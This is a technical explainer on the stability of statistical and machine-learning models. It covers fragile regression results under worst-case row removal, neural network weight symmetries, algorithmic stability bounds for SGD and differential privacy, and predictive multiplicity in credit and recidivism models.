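A wheat grower spreads nitrogen and potassium in almost equal amounts on every field, and fits a regression that predicts the extra yield from the two amounts. One refit gives nitrogen a weight of 2 and potassium a weight of 0, and another gives the reverse. For a field with 50 kilograms of each, both predict 100 kilograms of extra wheat. For a field with 50 kilograms of nitrogen and 49 of potassium, they predict 100 and 98.

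The data show clearly what happens when both amounts rise together, but contain almost no cases in which one rises alone. If both predictors have variance v and correlation ρ, and the noise in the yields has variance σ², then over n fields

Var(β̂₁ + β̂₂) = 2σ² / (n v (1 + ρ)) and Var(β̂₁ − β̂₂) = 2σ² / (n v (1 − ρ)).

At a correlation of 0.99, the standard error of the difference between the two weights is about 14 times that of their sum. Across refits, the weights add up to roughly 2, but the split between them varies much more.

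A miller who wants to forecast the harvest of farms that use the same mix can ignore how the model splits the gain between nitrogen and potassium, but the split matters to a grower who wants to find out what works. After the first refit, an adviser would say that potassium does nothing. The grower might then stop buying it, and would lose the whole gain if potassium was in fact responsible for it. The forecasts are also reliable only while farms keep using the same mix. For a field with 100 kilograms of nitrogen and no potassium, one model predicts 200 kilograms of extra wheat and the other predicts none.

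This is a better reason to watch parameters than the general argument about draws. Unstable weights are a sign that the predictions depend on a pattern in the data, and they show which kind of new case the refits will disagree on. But a developer can stabilise the weights without fixing the problem. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, would give weights near (1, 1) in every refit, even if only nitrogen had an effect. The weights would be stable because of the penalty, and the grower would still have no evidence about potassium.

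### A random subset and the worst subset

"Training on a different subset" can mean leaving out rows at random or leaving out the rows whose absence does the most damage. The two give very different results. Take a regression with n rows and remove 1 percent of them at random. The coefficient typically changes by a tenth of a standard error, because the removed rows push in different directions and mostly cancel out. Now remove the 1 percent whose influence scores push hardest in one direction. Broderick and colleagues show that the change is approximately

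√n × T × standard error,

where T depends mainly on the share of rows removed. For 1 percent it is about 0.027 if the influence scores follow a bell curve, and it can never exceed 0.1. With 10,000 rows the worst 1 percent moves the coefficient by 2.7 standard errors, and with a million rows by 27.

As a dataset grows, the standard error of an estimate shrinks, but removing the most influential 1 percent of the rows still changes the estimate by about the same amount. An estimate can therefore be very precise and still depend on a small fraction of the rows. This can happen without outliers or a wrong model. Broderick and colleagues find it in simulated data that satisfy every assumption of the regression. Whether it happens depends on how large the effect is compared with the noise in the data.

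By the usual convention, a result is statistically significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Once √n × 0.027 exceeds 1.96, at about 5,400 rows, dropping the right 1 percent of the rows can make any insignificant result significant. A claim of "no significant effect" in a sample larger than this will therefore always fail the test, so failing it is only weak evidence against the claim.

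Random subsets are the right comparison for parameter stability under the two-part definition, because the definition concerns other draws from the same source. Bootstrap refits almost never hit the worst case, since the chance that a bootstrap sample leaves out a given set of 15 rows is about one in three million. The worst subset matters when rows go missing for a reason, when the population changes, or when someone can choose which rows to exclude.

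### Reversing published findings

Searching for the worst subset by trial and error is impractical because there are more than a billion ways to drop 4 rows out of 400, and at one second per refit the search would take 33 years. Broderick and colleagues instead fit the model once and calculate every row's influence on the result in question, such as the sign of a coefficient or the edge of its confidence interval. They sort the rows by influence and mark those that do most to prevent a reversal, until the sum of the marked rows' scores predicts that removing them would cause one. Then they remove those rows and refit. If the refit reverses the result, the result is certainly fragile, however rough the approximation was. If it doesn't, a smaller or better-chosen set might still do so.

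They applied the method to nine well-known studies in development and health economics. Seven were randomised trials of microcredit, small loans to poor households. Another used Oregon's lottery for Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. The last tested Progresa, a Mexican cash transfer programme, and measured consumption in the poor households that received money and in their better-off neighbours.

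| Study and outcome | Estimate (standard error) | Rows that reverse the sign | Rows that change its statistical significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcredit in Mexico, business profit | −4.5 (5.9) | 1 (0.01%) | 14 (0.08%) |
| Microcredit in Mongolia, business profit | −0.34 (0.22) | 16 (1.66%) | 2 (0.21%) |
| Medicaid in Oregon, health not poor | 0.099 (0.018) | 155 (0.66%) | 100 (0.43%) |
| Progresa, poor households, last period | 33.9 (4.5) | 697 (6.63%) | 435 (4.14%) |
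| Progresa, neighbours, last period | 21.5 (9.4) | 30 (0.70%) | 3 (0.07%) |

In the most dramatic-looking case, the Mexican microcredit trial, removing one household out of 16,561 changes the sign of the estimated effect on profits. The original estimate was smaller than its standard error, so the trial had never established a sign. More than a third of bootstrap samples would leave that household out anyway. Removing 15 households produces an estimated gain of 7.0 with a standard error of 2.6. These figures overstate the evidence that microcredit raises profits, because the standard error doesn't account for an analyst having picked the 15 households for their effect on the estimate.

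The Medicaid result is harder to dismiss. It lies 5.5 standard errors from zero, yet removing two-thirds of 1 percent of the respondents reverses it. The Mongolian estimate is only 1.5 standard errors from zero, but removing more than twice that share does not reverse it. Sample size explains most of the difference. The Medicaid estimate has a small standard error because the Oregon study had over 23,000 respondents, but its effect is smaller than the Mongolian one relative to the noise in individual answers.

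Cleaning the data doesn't necessarily help. The Progresa researchers had already removed households with very high consumption, all of them among the better-off neighbours, but the significance of the neighbours' results still depended on three households. Broderick and colleagues suggest treating fragile findings as less likely to hold in a somewhat different population, rather than discarding them. That seems right for the Medicaid lottery study, which still measured what happened in Oregon, though the results might differ in a state with slightly different residents.

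The approximation can fail badly. In a more complex model of all seven microcredit trials, it was used to find rows whose removal was predicted to reduce the estimated variation between countries, but refitting the model without those rows produced a much larger estimate.

*Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023) applies the same idea to gene activity in cells. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) applies it to Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that estimates one score per language model from people's votes between pairs of answers. Dropping two votes, or 0.003 percent of the total, put a different version of GPT-4 in first place. In both votes, the new leader had lost to a much weaker model. The two versions were therefore practically tied.

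### Searching, certifying and testing

Adding up influence scores ignores how rows interact. If two outliers lie close together, removing either one may barely move the regression line because the other still holds it in place, so neither looks important alone. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, compared several search methods on simulated and real regressions and found that many of them failed to detect fragile results. Only a simple greedy search, which removes the most influential row, refits, and repeats, passed all their tests.

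Greedy search has its own weakness, because it can never put a row back. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, give an example with five points in which the most influential single point doesn't belong to the most influential set of three. They also found a way to search exactly, for one coefficient at a time. Write x̃ for the predictor of interest after subtracting the part that the other predictors explain, and r̃ for the residual. Removing a set S changes the coefficient by

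(sum of x̃ᵢr̃ᵢ over the rows in S) / (sum of x̃ᵢ² over the rows not in S).

The search starts from a guess η for the largest possible change, ranks the rows by x̃ᵢr̃ᵢ + ηx̃ᵢ², and takes the top k. The change from removing these rows becomes the next η, and the search repeats until the set stays the same. In the reported timing runs, this usually took three rounds, and finding the worst 100,000 rows out of a million took less than a fifth of a second. The result is exact as long as the subtraction that produced x̃ stays fixed when rows are removed.

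In the microcredit trials, removing 15 rows is enough to reverse the sign of the estimated effect in every country, whereas the sorting method needed 16 in Mongolia. Greedy search often predicted nearly the right amount of change but chose different rows from the exact search. In one direction in the Mongolian trial, it got stuck and fell steadily further behind. Huang and colleagues rated greedy search well, which is consistent with these results because they asked whether a small set can overturn a conclusion, not which set is the worst. Someone who wants to inspect the rows for errors needs the exact search.

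Failing to find a small set of rows whose removal reverses a result doesn't prove that no such set exists. Freund and Hopkins (2023), in *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, found that ruling one out was still a serious computational problem for regressions with three or more dimensions. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, made progress with a method that calculates, for any dataset, a number of removals below which no reversal is possible. One of the 14 regressions they audited tests whether democracies publish more accurate growth figures than dictatorships. Earlier methods had found 110 rows out of 3,895 whose removal reverses the answer, and the new method proves that at least 29 must be removed. For one of the Progresa regressions both numbers are 5, so the minimum is exactly 5. For the most robust Medicaid outcome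 they are 257 and 77, so the minimum could be anywhere from 77 to 257.

Rubinstein and Hopkins also show that the problem of nearly identical predictors can be hidden in a dataset. In their example, a second predictor equals 1 for about 1 percent of the rows and 0 for the rest, and removing any 158 rows leaves the sign of the main coefficient unchanged. Tiny changes to the second predictor in the other 99 percent of rows make the regression extremely fragile. If the few rows with a 1 are then removed, only these tiny variations determine the second coefficient, and the main coefficient shifts to compensate. Two of the standard search methods don't detect this fragility.

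These numbers don't show how much influence is normal. The most influential set in any dataset will seem to have a large effect because it was selected for that effect. Konrad and Kuschnig use a hypothesis test to check whether a set's influence is excessive. They set the suspect rows aside, split the rest into blocks, find the largest influence in each block, and use the results to estimate how large the maximum would be by chance. Their test shows that a change of sign is an unreliable indicator of excessive influence. In a dataset of 20,800 law students, 77 rows reverse the sign of one coefficient, from −0.04 to 0.11, and the test finds this within normal variation, but it finds the influence of a set of 17 rows excessive even though they only move the same coefficient to −0.02.

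The test is most useful for finding errors. In data on 1,295 sparrows, removing one bird reveals a clear relation between head length and leg length, raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.22. That bird's two measurements fit well with the other birds' if they are swapped, so somebody may have typed them into the wrong columns. However, the test assumes that the predictors and residuals are independent, which analysts can't always take for granted.

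### Why raw weights mislead in neural networks

Everything so far depends on each coefficient meaning the same thing in every refit. The coefficient on income multiplies income, whichever sample the lender used. A neural network's weights don't have a fixed meaning that carries over from one refit to the next.

Two networks can have different weights and still compute the same function. For example, suppose a network has two hidden units, each of which multiplies the input x by a weight and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and the network adds the two outputs. It computes the absolute value of x whether the weights are 1 and −1 or −1 and 1, because swapping the units doesn't change the sum. But a weight-by-weight comparison of the two versions would find that every hidden weight has the opposite sign.

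A layer with 100 hidden units can be arranged in more than 10¹⁵⁷ orders without changing the function it computes. Rescaling adds infinitely many more equivalent versions. For example, a developer can multiply the weights going into one of these units by 1,000 and divide the weights coming out by 1,000 without changing any prediction. The raw distance between two refits can therefore be arbitrarily large even when the models make identical predictions. A small distance doesn't guarantee similar predictions either, because a tiny change to a weight that feeds a large one can alter the output a lot.

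Averaging the weights fails for the same reason. Both networks compute the absolute value exactly, but the average of 1 and −1 is 0, so the network halfway between them outputs 0 for every input.

### Aligning networks and connecting them

Researchers have turned this failure into a test. They take two trained networks with parameters θ_A and θ_B, move along the straight line between them,

θ(t) = (1 − t) θ_A + t θ_B for t from 0 to 1,

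and measure the loss at each step. If it stays low the whole way, the networks have linear mode connectivity. If it rises in the middle, the height of the rise is the barrier between them. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) credits Frankle and colleagues with the first study of this property, in 2020. Networks from unrelated starts usually fail the test, but Frankle and colleagues found that it works for networks that share the first part of their training and then continue with different random choices, as *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) recounts. Early training seems to fix which unit does which job.

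Researchers can first align networks that started from different weights. One method feeds the same inputs to both networks, pairs each unit in the first with the unit in the second that responds most similarly, and reorders the second network to match, layer by layer. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) cites as background a 2022 conjecture that suitable reordering would place independently trained networks in a single low-loss region. The evidence is good for some networks, such as ResNets, a common family of image classifiers. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) reports that, after alignment, independently trained ResNets have almost no barrier between them on a benchmark of small photographs. Alignment works better for wider networks and worse for deeper ones. Another approach fixes some of each unit's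 weights before training so that the units aren't interchangeable.

The newest results suggest that a low barrier between two refits does not prove that they found the same parameters in a different order. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* cites 2026 work in which very wide networks became connected without any alignment. The explanation offered there is that wide layers have enough spare capacity for the merged network to run the two originals side by side and act much like an average of their predictions. If so, two networks can have a low barrier between them even though their units have nothing in common.

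The test also measures average loss, so two networks with a flat line between them can still give different answers to the same applicant. Most of these experiments vary the seed, whereas the two-part definition concerns different training data. They show that raw distance exaggerates the difference between networks, but they don't establish how much a network changes with its training sample.

### What "stable parameters" can mean for a network

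A tester can avoid the problem of order and scale by comparing layer outputs instead of parameters. The tester records one layer's outputs for a few thousand inputs and calculates how similar each pair of inputs looks in those outputs. The tester then does the same for a refit and compares the two tables of similarities. Reordering the units changes neither table, so the units don't have to be aligned. Centred kernel alignment, a widely used score of this kind, runs from 0 to 1. A high score means that the two layers group the inputs in much the same way, although a few dominant patterns can produce a high score even when finer distinctions differ.

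Comparing feature importances is easier to explain to a client. The tester shuffles one input, such as income, across the cases, records how much accuracy falls, and repeats this for every input and every refit. If income ranks first in one refit and ninth in another, an explanation based on a single model is unreliable. The method works for any type of model and doesn't require inspecting the weights.

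It doesn't solve the wheat grower's problem. Shuffling the nitrogen amounts ruins the predictions of the model with weights (2, 0) but doesn't affect those of the model with weights (0, 2), even though the two models' predictions match on almost every real field. A large network with many overlapping inputs can have thousands of such hidden differences. AESIA's remark that valid models may disagree about relevance applies here, but a vote among the refits would not show which fertiliser works. To find out, the grower would need data from fields with unequal amounts of the two fertilisers.

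For a regression with clearly separate predictors, "stable parameters" can be taken literally, and a standard error measures the stability. For a neural network, the phrase is meaningful only if the tester says whether they compared weights after alignment, similarities inside a layer, or the importance of each input. None of these measurements can replace checking the predictions, including predictions for cases where inputs that usually vary together do not.

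## Stable predictions when the training data vary: the mathematics

Predictions are easier to compare than parameters, because a predicted chance of repayment means the same thing whichever refit produced it. The theory of algorithmic stability deals with how much the loss on a prediction changes when one training example is removed or replaced. Mathematicians have used it mainly to prove that a model will do about as well on new cases as it did in training.

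Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, introduced the strictest definition, uniform stability, and compared it with weaker ones. Let ℓ(S, z) be the loss on case z of the model trained on S, and let S₋ᵢ be S without its i-th example. A training procedure has uniform stability β if

|ℓ(S, z) − ℓ(S₋ᵢ, z)| ≤ β for every training set S of size n, every i and every case z.

It has hypothesis stability β if

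E |ℓ(S, z) − ℓ(S₋ᵢ, z)| ≤ β for every i,

where E stands for the average over training sets S and new cases z from the same source. (This β has nothing to do with regression coefficients.)

Uniform stability and hypothesis stability both limit how much the loss on one case changes when one example is removed from the training data. Uniform stability limits the largest change over all datasets, including ones that the data source would almost never produce, so refitting a model on one dataset with examples removed cannot establish it. Hypothesis stability limits only the average change. For yes-or-no decisions, comparing losses is equivalent to comparing predictions, because two models have the same loss on a case only if they make the same decision.

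### An average and a nearest neighbour

Suppose a lender records what fraction of each past loan the borrower repaid, and predicts the average of these n values for everyone. Removing the value xᵢ changes the average by

(xᵢ − average of the other values) / n.

All the values lie between 0 and 1, so removing one loan changes the prediction by at most 1/n. If the loss is the distance between the prediction and the outcome, it also changes by at most 1/n, so the procedure has uniform stability 1/n, or 0.0001 with 10,000 loans. This limit holds even if an adversary chooses both the file and the loan to remove, for example by removing the only fully repaid loan from a file where the other 9,999 are total losses.

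A nearest-neighbour rule predicts that each new applicant will have the same outcome as the most similar past borrower. Suppose the most similar borrower defaulted and the second most similar repaid. Removing the borrower who defaulted reverses the prediction, however many other loans are in the file. The uniform stability is therefore 1 at any sample size, the worst possible value for a loss of 0 or 1.

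Yet Elisseeff, Evgeniou and Pontil (2005) show in *Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms* that the rule's hypothesis stability is at most 1/n. Removing a loan can change the decision only for applicants who are closer to it than to any other loan. Each applicant has one nearest loan, so the shares of applicants nearest to each of the n loans add up to 1. All the loans come from the same source, so each one's share is 1/n on average. Removing one loan out of 10,000 therefore changes at most one decision in 10,000 on average, but each affected applicant gets the opposite decision.

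### From stability to accuracy on new cases

The training error is a model's average loss on its training set, and the true error is its expected loss on new cases. Bousquet and Elisseeff prove that if a procedure has uniform stability β and its losses lie between 0 and M, the probability that the true error exceeds the training error by more than g is at most

exp( −2n (g − 2β)² / (4nβ + M)² ) for any g above 2β.

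The proof first bounds the average gap. If we replace one training example with a fresh one and retrain, the new model has not seen the old example, so its expected loss on that example equals the true error. The swap is one removal and one addition, so it changes that loss by at most 2β, and the average gap is therefore at most 2β. The proof then shows that the gap is rarely far from its average. Replacing one example changes the gap by at most 4β + M/n, and a quantity that depends only slightly on each of many independent examples is nearly constant.

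With n = 10,000 training examples, β = 1/n, losses of at most 1 and a gap of 0.1, the denominator is 5² = 25 and the exponent is about −8, which gives a failure probability of about 0.03 percent. A lender with an average training loss of 0.08 could be almost certain that the true average is below 0.18. With 1,000 examples, the same calculation gives a failure probability of up to 46 percent.

Hypothesis stability supports a weaker guarantee, and not for the training error. Under the nearest-neighbour rule, each training case is its own nearest neighbour, so the training error is zero however badly the rule predicts. The guarantee applies instead to the leave-one-out error, which comes from cross-validation with one case left out at a time. For this error, the failure probability is at most

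(M² + 6Mnβ) / (2ng²).

With the same numbers as before, this is 0.035, about a hundred times the bound for uniform stability.

### Why a penalty makes regression stable

Ridge regression is one of a family of methods that choose weights w to minimise the average loss plus a penalty:

(1/n) × [ ℓ₁(w) + … + ℓₙ(w) ] + λ‖w‖².

Here ℓᵢ(w) is the loss on example i, ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the loss is convex, meaning that it curves upwards or runs straight but never bends down. Suppose also that it changes by at most σ when a prediction changes by 1, and that no input vector is longer than κ. Bousquet and Elisseeff prove that the uniform stability then satisfies

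β ≤ σ²κ² / (2λn).

The proof relies on the shape of the penalty. Because of it, moving the weights a distance d away from the minimum raises the total by at least λd². Let w be the best weights with example i and w′ the best weights without it, and let d be the distance between them. Moving from w to w′ raises the full total by at least λd², and moving back raises the total without example i by at least λd². When these two increases are added, everything cancels except the terms for the removed example:

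(1/n) × [ ℓᵢ(w′) − ℓᵢ(w) ] ≥ 2λd².

Moving the weights by d changes any prediction by at most κd, and so any loss by at most σκd. Hence 2λd² ≤ σκd/n, which gives d ≤ σκ/(2λn). Multiplying by σκ shows that any loss changes by at most σ²κ²/(2λn).

If the loss is the absolute error, σ is 1. With κ = 1 and 10,000 examples, a penalty of λ = 0.5 guarantees a stability of 0.0001, or 1/n, and λ = 0.01 guarantees only 0.005. Some papers write the penalty as half of λ‖w‖², which doubles the bound to σ²κ²/(λn).

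The proof first limits how far the weights can move, so these methods have parameter stability as well as prediction stability. The weights can still be wrong, as with the wheat grower's fertilisers. A strong penalty also makes the predictions fit the training data less closely, and Bousquet and Elisseeff note that a procedure which is stable in their sense must make a significant number of training errors.

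A developer would therefore like to keep λ small, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee once λ falls to about 1/√n. This is a serious limitation because, as Feldman and Vondrak (2018) explain in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, the lowest expected error in several standard problems requires a stability of about 1/√n. With 10,000 examples, that stability is 0.01, and the theorem's bound on the probability of a gap above 0.1 is 99.9 percent. They prove that the average squared gap is at most 16γ² + 2/n, where γ is the uniform stability when one example is replaced rather than removed. With γ = 0.01, this lowers the bound on the probability of a gap above 0.1 to 18 percent.

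### Classifiers that only answer yes or no

The theory works poorly for classifiers that output only +1 or −1. Their loss on each case is 0 or 1, so removing a training example changes it by either 0 or 1. If the uniform stability is below 1, the change must always be 0. Replacing examples one at a time can then turn any training set into any other without ever changing the classifier. Kutin and Niyogi (2013), in *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error*, a paper that dates from 2002, conclude that the training procedure must ignore its data and return the same classifier for every training set.

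Bousquet and Elisseeff avoid this problem by measuring the stability of the score that determines the decision. If removing one loan changes every applicant's score by at most β, only applicants whose scores lie within β of the cut-off can get a different decision. In their theorem, training cases too close to the cut-off count as full or partial errors, even if the decisions are right.

Another solution is to average over seeds, as Elisseeff and colleagues do when they extend the definitions to training procedures with random choices, such as neural networks and bagging. Suppose a lender's model approves an applicant under 70 percent of seeds when trained on the full file, and under 69.9 percent when one loan is missing. The expected loss changes by only 0.001. But two runs on the same file with different seeds disagree about this applicant 42 percent of the time, so a procedure can be very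 stable in this averaged sense and still have a high flip rate between seeds.

Kutin and Niyogi instead keep the plain decisions and allow exceptions. Under their definitions, replacing one training example must cause little change for all but a small share δ of the possible draws.

| Definition | What changes by at most β | For which training sets |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform stability | Loss on every possible case | All |
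| Weak hypothesis stability | Loss on every possible case | All but a share δ |
| Training stability | Loss on the example swapped in, and average loss on the examples that stay | All but a share δ |
| Hypothesis stability | Loss on a new case | On average |
| Weak error stability | True error | All but a share δ |

### How far stability explains generalisation

A model generalises if its true error is close to its training error. Uniform stability of order 1/n guarantees this in large samples, but many procedures generalise without it. Suppose a lender has three ready-made scorecards and adopts the one that makes the fewest mistakes on its past loans. If two scorecards are almost tied, removing one loan can change which one the lender adopts and reverse the decision for every applicant on whom they disagree, so the uniform stability is 1. The procedure still generalises because the lender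 chose from a short list. With 10,000 loans, a standard inequality shows that the probability that any of the three has a true error more than 0.1 above its training error is below 10⁻⁸⁶.

If one scorecard is truly the best, near-ties become exponentially rare as the file grows, so the procedure has weak hypothesis stability. Other procedures lack even this. Suppose a program learns an age limit from labelled examples. It places the limit between the oldest person labelled "no" and the youngest labelled "yes", at a point that depends on the average age in the sample. Replacing almost any example moves the limit slightly, and anyone between the old and new limits gets a different answer. The program still generalises, because a large sample contains very few such people. It satisfies Kutin and Niyogi's training stability, which concerns only cases in the data.

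Weak error stability is not enough to show that the training error can be trusted, because a model's true error can stay steady from one refit to the next and still be far from its training error. Suppose a lender's model looks up each applicant in the training file, repeats the recorded outcome if it finds one, and otherwise predicts repayment. The model has weak error stability, since replacing one loan barely changes its true error. Its training error is 0, but if 20 percent of new applicants default, its true error is about 20 percent, however many loans the lender collects.

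Training stability avoids both problems. It is also necessary and sufficient for low true error when some available classifier is always right and the procedure picks one that makes no training errors. In that setting, though, the equivalence is nearly circular. The model is right about any example in its training set, so if swapping in a new example doesn't change the model's answer on it, the model was already right about it. A model that is already right about almost every new example has low true error by definition. *Algorithmic Stability and Uniform Generalization* proves a similar equivalence for a broader class of losses.

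Even a perfect account of the gap between training and test error would not explain why the training error is low. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, argue that no theory can guarantee low error without assumptions about which patterns are likely. They also find it unclear whether the classical explanations for why models don't overfit apply to practical neural networks.

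Uniform stability gives no useful guarantee for a training procedure that can memorise random labels. Suppose coin flips decide the labels in a training set, and a network memorises all of them, as large networks can if they train for long enough. Its training error is 0 and its true error is 50 percent. The average gap between the two errors can never exceed 2β, so β must be at least 0.25 at any sample size. Since uniform stability covers all datasets, the same β applies when the procedure trains on real labels, and the bound is too loose to be useful even if the network predicts those labels very well. A useful guarantee for such networks has to take account of the data or limit the training.

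### Stochastic gradient descent

In *Train faster, generalize better*, Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) seek stability by limiting the training. They study stochastic gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks. At each step, the program picks a training example at random and moves the parameters a small distance in the direction that reduces the loss on that example fastest.

Imagine two runs with the same seed on two datasets that differ in one example. The runs start from the same parameters and use the examples in the same order, so they stay identical until they reach the example that differs. Each step has a 1 in n chance of picking it. When that happens, the two runs move in different directions, and the distance between them grows by at most 2αL, where α is the step size and L limits how strongly one example can pull on the parameters. At all other steps, both runs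 use the same example. If the loss is convex and the steps are small enough, these shared steps never push the runs further apart. After T steps, the expected loss on any case therefore differs by at most

2αL²T / n.

With L = 1, steps of 0.01 and 10,000 examples, this bound is 0.02 after one pass through the data and 0.2 after ten. After 50 passes it reaches 1 and gives no information about losses of at most 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that long training with large steps can weaken the guarantee even while the training loss keeps falling. If the loss also curves upwards everywhere, as it does with a ridge penalty, each step in which the runs use the same example pulls them closer together, and the bound no longer depends on the length of training.

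Because a neural network's loss is not convex, a step that both runs share can multiply the distance between them by up to 1 + αb, where α is the step size and b limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes. With b = 1 and a step size of 0.01, one pass through 10,000 examples could multiply a small difference by about 10⁴³.

Hardt and colleagues still obtain a bound by shrinking the steps in proportion to 1/t, where t is the step number. The two runs probably won't use the differing example until well into the first pass, and by then the steps are too small to move the runs far apart. If the first step is at most 1 and L and b are also 1, the bound for 10,000 examples is 0.03 after one pass and 0.28 after a hundred. Ordinary gradient descent uses every example at every step, including the differing one, and it isn't uniformly stable for non-convex losses.

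They also tested the idea by training pairs of networks on datasets that differed in one image or piece of text. Both networks in a pair started from the same weights, so the raw distance between their parameters is a reasonable measure, which it would not be for unrelated networks. This distance grew more slowly than the number of steps, even where the theory allowed exponential growth, so the bounds are pessimistic. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the distance grew much faster when the differing example came early in each pass. Halving the step size roughly halved the gap between training and test error.

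These experiments kept the random seed fixed and the theorems average over it, so neither shows how much a network changes when a developer retrains it with a new seed. The results also cover replacing only one training example, whereas a fresh sample replaces all of them. A limit of 0.0001 per example allows a total change of up to 1 across 10,000 replacements.

### Deep networks in recent work

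The 1/t schedule is the main obstacle to applying these bounds in practice. By step 10,000, the step size is 10,000 times smaller than at the start, and training becomes very slow. Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, write that developers rarely use this schedule. In their test on small photographs, a standard image classifier learned faster and became more accurate with step sizes proportional to 1/√t than with 1/t.

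Ma and colleagues prove a stability bound for these larger steps. It applies to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a positive number c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. A yes-or-no decision uses only the sign of the output, so it depends on the direction of the weight vector, not its length. In the main case, the output grows with the cube of c and the weight vector gets shorter during training. The slope of the loss shrinks even faster than the vector, so the same step size turns the vector less. The direction can therefore settle at the 1/t rate even though the step size shrinks only as 1/√t.

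The result covers many common network layers and allows repeated passes through the data. But it assumes noisy labels and a training loss that never falls below half of the best achievable true loss, which excludes networks that fit their training data almost perfectly. Ma and colleagues show why they need the assumption about training loss. If the best achievable true loss is 0.2 and the training loss is 0, the gap between the network's true loss and its training loss is at least 0.2, so it cannot vanish. Their main result also uses a simplified loss that ignores how confident a correct answer is.

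Others have changed the training method, for example by adding noise to each step, or have assumed a property close to convexity. *Non-Asymptotic Optimization and Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gauss-Newton in Overparameterized Models* (2025) uses uniform stability to prove bounds for deep networks with many spare parameters, but for a training method that also uses the curvature of the loss. Hardt and colleagues had left open whether stability is harmed by momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) reports that training with momentum is stable.

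These results make it more plausible that limited training keeps networks stable, but each covers only part of what developers do. Developers can't yet calculate a useful limit on how much one training example could have changed the predictions of an ordinary deep network trained until it fits its data.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy gives such a limit by design. Its purpose is to stop anyone from learning much about a single person from a trained model. A training procedure with random choices is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one example and any set O of possible models,

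P(training on S gives a model in O) ≤ e^ε × P(training on S′ gives a model in O).

When ε is small, the two datasets produce almost the same distribution of models, so someone who sees the model can learn little about whose record was in the data. Feldman and Vondrak describe this as a form of uniform stability for randomised procedures. If losses lie between 0 and 1, replacing one example changes the expected loss on any case by at most e^ε − 1. This bound is 0.105 for ε = 0.1 but 1.72 for ε = 1, which is no restriction because the expected loss can't change by more than 1 anyway.

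Uniform stability alone does not protect privacy. The lender's average has a stability of 1/n, but anyone who knows the average and all the values except one can calculate the missing value exactly. Adding random noise prevents this. With 10,000 values, replacing one moves the average by at most 0.0001, and suitable noise with a typical size of 0.001 is enough for ε = 0.1. A more stable procedure needs less noise for the same ε.

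However, the noise changes with every run, so if the lender trains a private model twice on the same file, the second may reject an applicant whom the first approved. The privacy guarantee does not limit how often this happens.

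## Individual predictions that change from one refit to the next

A lender approves everyone whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 0.50. When it refits the model on different samples, each applicant's score varies around that applicant's own average with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the scores follow a bell curve, an applicant who averages 0.52, which is 0.4 standard deviations above the cut-off, falls below it in about 34 percent of refits. An applicant who averages 0.65, which is three standard deviations above the cut-off, falls below it in about one refit in 740.

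| Average score | Share of refits that reject | Chance that two refits disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.52 | 34% | 45% |
| 0.55 | 16% | 27% |
| 0.60 | 2% | 4% |
| 0.65 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

These changes barely affect average accuracy. Suppose 1,000 applicants have average scores across refits that are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the averages are right, so that 52 percent of the people who average 0.52 repay. Two refits then make opposite decisions about roughly 56 applicants. One refit is right about each of them and the other is wrong, but nearly all 56 have close to even odds of repaying, so each refit is right about half the time. If applicants' scores move independently of one another, both refits are about 75 percent accurate and typically differ by less than one percentage point. A lender that could use everyone's average score would gain only a quarter of a percentage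 point in accuracy. A developer who compares only accuracy therefore has no reason to suspect that the refits disagree about one applicant in 18.

### Predictive multiplicity, underspecification and churn

In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman drew attention to the fact that different models can be equally accurate. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. He worried that such models explain the data differently. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019), Marx, Calmon and Ustun focused on the people who receive conflicting predictions from such models.

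They start from a baseline model h₀, the most accurate one on the training data, and choose a tolerance ε. Every model whose training error exceeds the baseline's by at most ε counts as a competitor. Two measures then describe how much the competitors conflict with the baseline:

- Ambiguity is the share of cases for which at least one competitor gives a different prediction from h₀.
- Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if a single competitor replaced h₀.

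Their example has 100 people and two yes-or-no facts about each, with 25 people for every combination. The outcome is positive when exactly one of the facts is true. No linear rule gets all four groups right. The best ones get three right, which makes them 75 percent accurate, and there are four such rules, each wrong about a different group. Replacing one with another changes 50 predictions, so discrepancy is 50 percent. Everyone's prediction depends on which rule the developer picks, so ambiguity is 100 percent.

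Accuracy limits discrepancy, because two models can't disagree on a yes-or-no question more often than the sum of their error rates. Discrepancy is therefore at most twice the baseline's error rate plus ε, which allows a lot of conflict when the baseline is inaccurate. Marx and colleagues studied 5,380 people from the records that ProPublica, an American news organisation, had published on COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending. Their baseline's error rate in predicting rearrest was 32.7 percent, so with a tolerance ε of one percentage point, discrepancy could be at most 66 percent. Actual discrepancy was 17 percent, and ambiguity was 44 percent. Across eight datasets on reoffending and missed court dates, ambiguity ranged from 4 to 53 percent.

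These are worst-case figures, because the software searched all linear models for the ones that conflict with the baseline. When Marx and colleagues instead fitted 1,100 logistic regressions with different penalties, they found a discrepancy of 7 percent and an ambiguity of 10 percent. The 44 percent are people for whom a nearly equally accurate model makes the opposite prediction, but the next retraining wouldn't necessarily produce that model.

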